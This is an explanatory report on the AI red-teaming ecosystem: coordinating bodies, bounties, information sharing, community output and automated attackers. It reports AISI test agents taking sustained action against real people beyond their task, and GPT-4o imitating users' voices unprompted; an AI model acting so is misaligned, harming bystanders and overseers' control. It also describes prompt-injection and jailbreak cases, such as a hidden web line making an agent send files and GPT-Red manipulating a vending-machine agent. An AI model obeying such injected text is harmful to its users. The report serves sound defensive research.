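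Cathedral sells security tools and stood to gain publicity from a break-in at a leading AI developer, while Anthropic had reason to make the intrusion sound small. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s invitation. According to 凤凰网, he said that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though the risk from connected software is common and hard to control.

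The dispute is partly about whose permission a tester needs. Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but it cannot authorise attacks on a supplier's software, which may also hold other companies' data. Real attackers ignore that boundary, so testers who respect it will miss some of the routes attackers use. The practical answer is to get the supplier's consent as well, or to stop at the first sign of a flaw and report it to both companies. Anthropic protected itself by disabling the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, but the suppliers' other customers also needed a warning.

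It is also unclear how much a tester may look at after getting into a system. Opening one harmless file can prove that the tester had access, but showing that sensitive material is at risk requires looking at some of it. An AI agent makes this harder to control, because it can read thousands of messages before a person notices. Bounty rules for agents could limit the number of records opened and require testers to keep complete logs and stop as soon as they reach personal data.

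A week after the story appeared, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would work with OpenAI's staff to test the company's defences, using OpenAI's models. This arrangement lets both sides agree on specific limits before a test begins, whereas a public bounty can set only general ones. But few volunteers will be invited to work this way, and the company chooses them.

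## Bodies that coordinate testing

The arrangement between OpenAI and Cathedral sets terms for one company and one group of testers. When an attack works on several companies' models, or a tester and a company disagree about what happened, an outside body has to help. Four bodies do some of this work: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, an international network of such institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

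### Six jobs

A coordinating body can do at least six jobs, each with different requirements. To convene testers and developers, it only has to give them a good reason to attend. To set methods, it needs enough technical standing for others to adopt its definitions and scoring rules. To hold sensitive data, such as attacks that still work, it needs secure computers and the trust of whoever supplied the data. It must be independent of both sides to settle disputed results, and quick and discreet to pass warnings between rivals. If a developer refuses access to a model, the body can compel it only if a law gives it that power.

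Some of these jobs conflict. A company may tell a discreet intermediary about an embarrassing flaw, but probably not if the intermediary can also fine the company. American pilots report their errors to NASA instead of the FAA for the same reason.

| Job | UK AISI | CAISSI | International Network | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Yes | Yes | Yes, its main job | Yes, for its members |
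| Set methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far for automated tests | Yes, for its members |
| Hold sensitive data | Yes | Yes | Members keep their own | Members share under an agreement |
| Settle disputed results | In contests | In contests | No | No |
| Pass warnings between rivals | No formal channel | No formal channel | No | Yes, among members |
| Compel access | No | No | No | No |

Among the Network's members, the European Union has gone furthest towards compelling developers to give access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, while UK AISI and CAISI depend on the developer's consent.

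### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its staff wrote the testing tool Inspect, ruled on appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and hold the full set of attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

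The institute's weak point is that it depends on agreements with individual companies for access to unreleased models, and a company can decline. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A few refusals may not mean a lasting policy, but the institute could not overrule them.

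If the institute lost early access, it could still buy access to released models like any customer and download open-weight ones. Its researchers found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would therefore discover new cyber capabilities months after the companies had built them, when a warning would be much less useful.

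The institute has also had to stop work because of its own mistake. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

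Other testers can copy those repairs because the institute published them, along with a report on the incident. But during the pause, anyone who relied on the institute for the most dangerous cyber tests had to wait or go elsewhere.

### The American centre in 2026

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of its NIST web page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not mean that the centre tests only future systems.

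The centre's leadership changed repeatedly during the year. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

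In October the White House began to take a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

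A month later the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials for the last claim, though the October report supports them. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others cited in the story think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

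The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, but it continued to issue guidance. The latest safety report in NIST's news list dates from 23 July, the week Fall's resignation became public, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise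 could not.

The missing reports would help red-teamers more than the guidance does. A report on a named model lets outsiders check a developer's claims and compare its products with others, while guidance only helps them run their own tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also leaves out much of what red-teamers find. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act, which excludes cases where an agent leaks files because of a prompt injection.

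The centre still brings people together. More than 400 people attended its parent institute's workshop on AI incidents in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. A large meeting can show that people want a channel for warnings, but someone still has to build and run one.

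Resignations, new reporting lines and small budgets are ordinary in government and don't require bad faith, but they can interrupt the work of everyone who depends on a single national host. Testers can keep using a method after its author has stopped work, and a second custodian can keep a copy of sensitive data, as UK AISI does with the Arena's attacks. But refereeing and publishing assessments stop as soon as the host stops, unless another body already has the staff and access to take over.

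### The International Network and its joint exercises

Ten governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They established it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network describes its new name as part of a shift towards the science behind AI tests. It has no power over its members or developers.

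Its most useful product has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare results. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Comparisons between unconnected teams, which don't coordinate their methods, deserve even more caution.

Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, which tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and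 resistance to jailbreaks. A language model judged the answers, and people who read each language checked them.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute relying on the judge alone could have mistaken the judge's errors in, say, Telugu for a weakness in the model. The participants concluded that future tests need translations adapted to each culture, clearer instructions for human judges, and scoring prompts that someone has already tried to break.

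Small differences between languages in such an exercise mean little. An even split would give about 120 prompts for each combination of language and category, and if a model answered 90% of them safely, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The exercise used prepared prompts, so it is better evidence about how to test in many languages than about what a determined attacker could do in them.

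The report lists participants from all ten of the Network's members except the United States. So the Network could run a large exercise without its richest member, which is home to most of the leading developers. The American and British institutes have also worked as a pair. On 23 July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which used a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test measures what a model can do for an attacker, so the assessment was not a red-teaming exercise.

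Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which does not cover red-teaming. They also published their views on open questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, including what they have learned about jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Both recommendations would suit red-teaming, although Canada's does not specify who should receive the withheld details.

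The United States brings national interests to the Network as well as scientific ones. NIST lists among CAISI's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Other members presumably have national interests too, even if they state them less bluntly. Members can agree on how to translate a prompt much more easily than they can agree that one member's leading company has released an unsafe model.

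### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its member companies had all signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced systems.

The agreement gives the forum the job of passing warnings between rivals, which none of the government bodies formally does. An association of developers suits this job because its members have the engineers who can act on a warning the same day. However, *AI Security Priorities* describes the forum as only partial infrastructure, with gaps in who takes part, its depth on security and how systematically its members share information.

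The forum is poorly suited to settling disputes because its members would be ruling on complaints about themselves or their competitors. A volunteer who finds an attack that works on six companies' models has no right to know whether the forum passed on the warning or whether anyone acted on it. Small companies that build on the members' models have a similar problem, because they rely on each member to warn its own customers.

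### How experts ranked the work

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, asked experts which security projects deserved attention first. Its researchers, mostly at the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND, interviewed five experts and listed 60 possible projects. At a later workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for work already under way.

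To rank the projects by importance, the researchers converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points and took the average. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that a new project shares the available benefit equally with those already under way.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
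|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats for AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Better ways to share information across industry and government | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |

Information sharing ranked second in importance because the researchers merged three projects and gave the combined project the highest of their three ranks. The highest-ranked project was about governments telling developers which hostile states and criminals are targeting them. A body through which companies could also warn one another ranked seventh. The ranking therefore supports information sharing in general, but is weaker evidence for a new channel between rival companies.

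The case for sharing information is that developers face the same attackers but learn about them separately. A few companies hold most of what is known about these attacks, and this knowledge goes out of date within months as models change. General cybersecurity channels were not designed to collect reports of AI failures, remove the sensitive details and send the rest to competing developers.

Red-teaming specifications scored well on cost-effectiveness because experts thought they would need little effort, few people were already working on them, or both. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a combined measure of these two factors, which is about 14 for the specifications and about 470 for the sharing body. The experts thought the sharing body was twice as important, but it scored more than thirty times as high on this measure. The specifications came third on the raw scores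 but second in the published ranking, because the researchers counted a higher-scoring project, on auditing AI companies, only in the list of important projects.

These specifications cover attacks on a company's own security, such as attempts to steal a model or sabotage its training. They would be of little use to a red-teamer who gets a chatbot to insult its users. The experts disagreed more about the importance of this project than about that of any other on the final list.

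The broad finding, that sharing is valuable but hard to set up, is more believable than the exact ranks in the table, which deserve little weight. If one of the 14 experts had rated a project 5 instead of 4, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough to lift the fifth most important project to first place. Only five of the 30 people invited to the opening interviews took part. Irregular also sells red-teaming, which the researchers disclosed and asked independent reviewers to consider.

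### Why companies hold back warnings

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer of the Heron model, discovers that a hidden line on a web page can make its agent send a user's files to a stranger. Attacks that work on one agent often work on others, so a rival's agent is probably vulnerable too. Warning the rival would protect the public, but Alder's managers and lawyers would see several reasons to wait.

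One obstacle to sharing is commercial secrecy. A useful warning might show rivals which safeguards a company uses, where they failed and perhaps which product it has not yet announced. Rivals could also benefit from the company's testing without contributing anything, so a sharing body could charge membership fees and expect every member to contribute. Anonymous reports help less than they would in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have written any given one. Only a few companies build leading models, so a reader could often guess the source. NIST has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. Such tools might let companies check for shared weaknesses without showing each other their logs.

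Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers. Describing an attack is very different, but a conversation about repairs could easily turn to release dates or which customers to cut off, so lawyers may limit all contact. Written rules restricting meetings to flaws and defences would reduce the risk, as would having a neutral organisation handle the messages.

Alder may also worry about liability. If the flaw later harms a customer, the warning proves that Alder knew about it, and when. Silence would not remove Alder's responsibility, but it would leave less evidence. Contracts with customers or suppliers can also limit what the company may disclose. *AI Security Priorities* suggests legal protection for companies that report in good faith. This protection should cover reporting a flaw but not failing to repair it, because otherwise a company could escape blame just by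 reporting.

A 2015 American law offers a partial model. It protects companies from lawsuits and exempts them from competition law when they share technical signs of cyber threats under certain rules. It would probably cover details of an attack that steals files, but not of a prompt that makes a chatbot give prisoners stereotyped ethnic names, so it leaves out much of AI red-teaming. The law has also proved unreliable, since Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

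Government information is often classified. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is using Alder's flaw, but it can tell only people with security clearances, and it may be unwilling to reveal how it found out. Alder's cleared staff might then be unable to tell its engineers why a repair is urgent. CAISI works with the intelligence agencies but leads only unclassified evaluations. Agencies could release a version without the sources, as they do for other cyber threats, but preparing it takes time and may remove details that engineers need.

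### One central body or several

*AI Security Priorities* favours a single organisation modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that serve banks, hospitals and energy companies. This organisation would collect reports, send warnings, coordinate responses and deal with government. The paper argues that these functions work better together because the people who analyse a report also know whom to warn. People who understand both machine learning and security are scarce, so spreading them over several bodies could leave each one short of staff.

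A centre also reduces paperwork. Ten developers would need 45 agreements if each made a separate one with every other, but only ten with one centre, or 20 with two centres that each deal with everyone. Two centres therefore still involve much less paperwork than none, provided that both accept the same report format.

If a central body loses its funding, its director or the companies' trust, all its functions suffer at once, and everyone who relies on them is affected. Software security had a scare of this kind over funding for the CVE list. Some of the body's jobs would also conflict, because companies might tell it less if it ruled on disputes about them.

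Overlapping bodies can check one another's findings. In 2024 the American and British institutes separately tried publicly known jailbreaks on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both found they could routinely get past the safeguards they tested. A finding is more convincing when two teams reach it using different methods and working for different governments. But overlap also duplicates work, and it lets a company that dislikes one body's methods take its model to another.

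Having several testing bodies provides much less protection if the same event can stop them all. UK AISI and CAISI answer to different governments, but both need permission from the same few companies to test unreleased models. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly withholding new models from UK AISI, while CAISI had no permanent director and was no longer publishing assessments. Neither institute gave the public a reliable source of independent results that month.

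Dividing the work among the existing bodies would suit them better than merging. The Frontier Model Forum could pass on urgent warnings, since its members can act on them fastest, and send a copy of each to a government institute that can check whether anyone responded. At least two institutes in different countries could hold the attack data and rule on disputes, and the Network could keep their methods and report formats the same. A volunteer could then file a report once, with whichever body she trusted, and the others would receive it too.

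## Venues, recruitment and what raises output

Most people who report flaws in AI systems learned to find them at a university, a hacker convention or an online contest. They want something for their time, such as a publication, prize money or a job. Venues offer different rewards, which affect what red-teamers look for and which findings they write up.

### Where red-teamers meet and publish

Academic red-teamers publish at both machine-learning and security conferences, as the works cited by Dziemian and colleagues show. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge paper, AgentDojo and JailbreakBench all appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign, appeared at the security conferences USENIX Security and ACM CCS. Reviewers at these conferences look for something new that other researchers can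 use, so a large collection of attacks is easier to publish than a single flaw in one product. Independent researchers often describe single flaws on blogs instead. Dziemian and colleagues cite four posts by the blogger Johann Rehberger on products including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

Competition tracks at conferences let people earn academic credit without writing their own paper. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026, teams predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. Red-teaming contests could copy its rewards, even though the task was not red-teaming. Every team becomes a group author of the paper on the results, and the top teams are also named individually and present their methods at a workshop. The ten best teams must release their code to appear in the final ranking. A red-teaming contest would have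 to relax this rule, because releasing a working attack is riskier than releasing prediction code.

At hacker conventions, people reward convincing demonstrations and tolerate blunt criticism. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) describes the Hackers' Almanack, a report linked to DEF CON and published with the University of Chicago. In it, Sven Cattell, the founder of DEF CON's AI Village, called red-teaming "B.S." A contractor who depends on AI developers for work would find such criticism harder to make.

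Weekend hackathons reward quick prototypes. They give participants time to try an idea, but rarely enough to establish how often a failure occurs. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11 to 13 December, is free to enter and offers $8,000 in cash prizes. Participants will build tools to determine whether a person is steering an AI agent or the agent is acting alone, a question that arose after UK AISI's agents acted against real people. Judges favour tools that detect problems early and will still work on next year's agents. Winners get a faster route into a research fellowship and help towards a publishable paper, and anyone who refers a winner receives the same prize.

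Between events, red-teamers talk in online groups, mostly on the chat service Discord. Members can find teammates and gain a reputation there, but contest rules may stop them from sharing their best attacks until an event ends.

### Why repeats and failures earn little credit

Nearly all these venues reward whoever finds something first. Conference reviewers judge originality, and bug bounties normally pay only the first person to report a bug. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel", although under the 2025 rules people could also earn money by using one idea on many models.

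Repeating someone else's test is useful because many attacks work only some of the time. But a researcher who spends a month confirming a published result has little new to report. Failing to reproduce the result may not show that the original was wrong, because the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. A few venues reward this work, such as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published studies.

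Failed attacks are even harder to publish, because a reader cannot tell whether the attack failed because the model was robust or because the tester lacked skill. Yet most attacks fail. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.97% of 214,271 attempts succeeded on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. If people report only their successes, other testers will waste time on ideas that have already failed, and nobody can calculate a success rate.

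A failed attack is informative when the tester reports how much effort went into it. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many forbidden requests, below an estimated $14,000. A developer can compare that figure with next year's, which would be impossible if the testers had reported only that their attacks failed.

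### From practice tasks to paid work

Newcomers need no qualifications to start on a practice site. One such site, Crucible, had 30 challenges involving language models during the period that Mulla and colleagues studied. The share of people who eventually solved a challenge they tried ranged from 95% on the easiest to 4% on the hardest. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved anything. CrowdStrike promises that anyone who can type can play its online game, though it designed the last levels for experts.

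The next step is to build a record that employers can check. In June 2025, Gray Swan began releasing practice tasks every Wednesday and recording each person's results on a profile (Gray Swan, 2025). The company reported that by then it had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time staff and some interns from its contestants, and had paid over $370,000 in prizes.

People who already work in security can take a course from the security firm SpecterOps, with eight hours of practical exercises and access to OpenAI's latest models (Lagonsin, 2026, *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*). Demand for these skills seems to be growing. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) lists red-teaming among the main focuses of AI security hiring.

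People rarely make a living from contests alone. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* profiles a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and made $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He said he began because he enjoyed watching the models fail.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that this community had grown to about 15,000 people, measured by participation in the company's Discord channel. He said it would have shrunk if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged. Even so, the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk as the work has become more technical. The best performer on the original site, when the work was less technical, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

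Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. The redesigned site therefore keeps its beginners' challenges open between contests. Gray Swan also invites the best performers to work on tests for its clients.

This is the company's own account, and Gray Swan benefits if AI developers believe that a large community is ready to test their products. Its website gives a higher figure, more than 23,000 people. Neither number measures how many people test regularly. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants, about 3% of the lower figure of 15,000. Fredrikson's remark about the shrinking pool is more believable than the totals because it is less flattering, although it also helps explain why the company redesigned its site.

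### Measuring what a community produces

Organisers usually report the number of successful attacks, which is easy to count but can be badly misleading. Suppose two teams test a library's chat assistant. The first submits 500 prompts that reveal the endings of novels, all variations on the same request for a bedtime story. The second submits 12 prompts that expose four different problems, one of which reveals what other readers have borrowed. The library then repairs three of the four. The second team's work is far more useful, even though the first team has over 40 times as many successes.

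A better account of output would give the number of distinct flaws, how serious they are and how many the developer has fixed. It would also list the languages, tools and kinds of harm the team tested, including those where it found nothing. Without this list, readers cannot tell a safe area from an untested one.

Distinct flaws in a model are hard to count. In software, two reports can be counted as the same flaw if a single repair fixes both, because an engineer changes a particular line of code. This rule is less reliable for models, because retraining may stop several unrelated attacks at once, or stop one wording of an attack but not another. An organiser would therefore need people to group the reports by cause, and should publish the grouping so that others can dispute it.

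Repairs are the best measure of practical benefit, but they depend on the developer as much as on the testers. Counting confirmed flaws alongside repairs keeps a team from looking unproductive when a company ignores its reports.

### Why a few people produce most of the successes

The 50 most active participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 80 attempts and two or three successes for each of the others. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. But because the two shares are so similar, persistence may explain the concentration better than skill does. If the same 50 people led both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but made about 60 times as many attempts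 each.

Activity on Crucible was similarly uneven. Users made 128 attempts on average, seven times the median, and one person made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

Research on ordinary software suggests that organisers will get more findings by recruiting more people than by keeping the most active ones happy. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne. The number of bugs rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so doubling the researchers went with about 2.14 times as many bugs. The Arena's data seem to favour keeping the most active people happy, since successes there kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

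Individual researchers, however, soon ran out of bugs to find in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated that a researcher's chance of finding a kth bug in a programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, making a tenth bug about 70 times less likely than a first. The total reward grew as k^1.40, or about 25-fold by the tenth bug, so the expected payoff fell to roughly a third. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly with each further bug, so researchers had good reason to move on to another company's product.

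Maillart and colleagues explain this by supposing that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of thought. Once someone has found the bugs that their mix lets them find, more effort achieves little, while a newcomer may see something different. They advise organisers to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who have already done well.

The two sets of results count different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. The bounties paid for valid bugs, and a researcher could not expect to be paid again for the same one, whereas the Arena also counted reworded copies of one idea. The organisers could check whether new flaws were becoming scarcer by plotting distinct flaws, instead of successes, against attempts.

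The bounty study's exponent of 1.10 does not prove that recruiting more people causes more discoveries, because programmes with many bugs or high rewards probably attract more researchers. The data also end in early 2016 and cover software bugs, which usually stay fixed after a repair. AI models change every few months, and each new version may give experienced testers new flaws to find, which is a reason to keep some veterans while recruiting newcomers.

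The rate of discovery in a bounty programme fell as time^−0.4 after launch, so by the thirtieth week it was about a quarter of the first week's rate. New programmes also drew researchers away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing attention to a product when it receives a major update, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards. OpenAI similarly runs short bounty campaigns on newly launched features, while its loyalty bonuses favour existing participants.

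Maillart and colleagues also question whether companies should use bounties to recruit staff, as Uber did in 2016, because people who do not expect a job may lose interest and each hire shrinks the crowd. They did not measure this effect, but Gray Swan's contests could suffer from it, since some of the best entrants leave for paid work and hobbyists may feel the event is no longer for them.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

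Duplicate findings earn no credit, but they can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another group and count how many have marks.

Suppose two teams test the same assistant without talking to each other. Team A finds 40 flaws, Team B finds 50, and 20 flaws appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found half of Team A's flaws. If Team B is equally good at finding every flaw, it has found half of all the flaws there are, so the total is about 100. In general,

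estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

Together the teams know of 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 flaws, which leaves about 30 of the estimated 100 undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about 25.

The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, so their findings overlap more and few flaws seem to remain. In the following invented example, the counts are again 40, 50 and 20, but the assistant really has 200 flaws.

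| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Found by Team A | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Found by Team B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 160 | 100 |

Separate estimates for easy and hard flaws add up to the right total here, while the combined estimate is only half the true number. But in practice, the organiser would not know in advance which flaws were hard, and an overlap of two is too small to rely on. If one team had missed one of the two shared flaws, the estimate for hard flaws would have roughly doubled.

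Other errors can push the estimate either way. Teams with the same training look in the same places, which makes the estimate too low. A flaw that shows up only in Telugu won't affect it if nobody on either team speaks the language. Teams that deliberately divide the work between them will share few findings, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate also depends on the judges recognising when two reports describe the same flaw. If they notice only 10 of the 20 matches, it doubles to 200.

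The method is most useful as a warning. If two capable teams share hardly any findings, many flaws probably remain. A large overlap is weaker evidence of safety, because the teams may think alike. To get an estimate, an organiser has to let two teams work independently on the same target and keep the duplicate findings, which means repeating some work.

### People and automated attackers

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts, but in 2024 they still often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

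Mulla and colleagues compared people who typed attacks by hand on Crucible with people who wrote programs to help them. The records covered 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025, with each person's work on each challenge counted as one case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases where they used automation and 47.6% of those where they worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but people who succeeded by hand were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes with automation.

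Two examples in the paper show why automated and manual attacks can each work. A program got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. On another challenge, a person found an imaginative way to extract a secret on the twelfth attempt.

The comparison probably exaggerates what automation itself contributes. Someone who writes a program is likely to be more skilled and more determined than a visitor who leaves after a few tries. Mulla and colleagues also counted mixed manual and automated work as automated, and they acknowledge that their method probably mislabelled some manual sessions. But people tend to automate the harder challenges, which would make automation look worse than it is. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Dreadnode, which owns the site. The study is good evidence that persistent testers with programs solve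 more of these puzzles, but it does not show that a program would do better than an equally persistent person.

Programs soon needed less human help. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave language models 70 Crucible challenges to solve on their own by writing code. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 (61%).

A year later, OpenAI trained a model specifically for attack. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the process, called self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train together. The attacker is rewarded for causing a real failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting while still finishing their task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger attacks.

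OpenAI tested GPT-Red in its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The human figure is hard to reconcile with the original contest. Dziemian and colleagues put 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 into their benchmark and took no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI may have measured something else, such as how often human attacks worked in its copy. It does not give the number of attempts on either side. The gap is large enough that GPT-Red may well still lead in a fairer comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

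GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then attack the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, make the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the attacks to the machine's developer, Andon Labs, which is testing new safeguards.

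The greatest benefit has been in fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection test, it fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The first figure is weak evidence of resistance to other attackers, since the model was trained against GPT-Red. The second is better evidence of general progress, although OpenAI designed and ran that test too.

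OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", but it was probably not the first to use it. People used a strategy of the same name in nearly 14,000 attempts in the 2025 Arena, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. The two may differ in detail, since OpenAI's version was a direct attack and the Arena's were indirect.

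People are still needed to find failures that nobody has thought to specify, because an automated attacker needs a goal and a way to recognise success. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes such a failure. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program built to look for forbidden answers would probably have missed this. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that involve images or a long exchange with the target.

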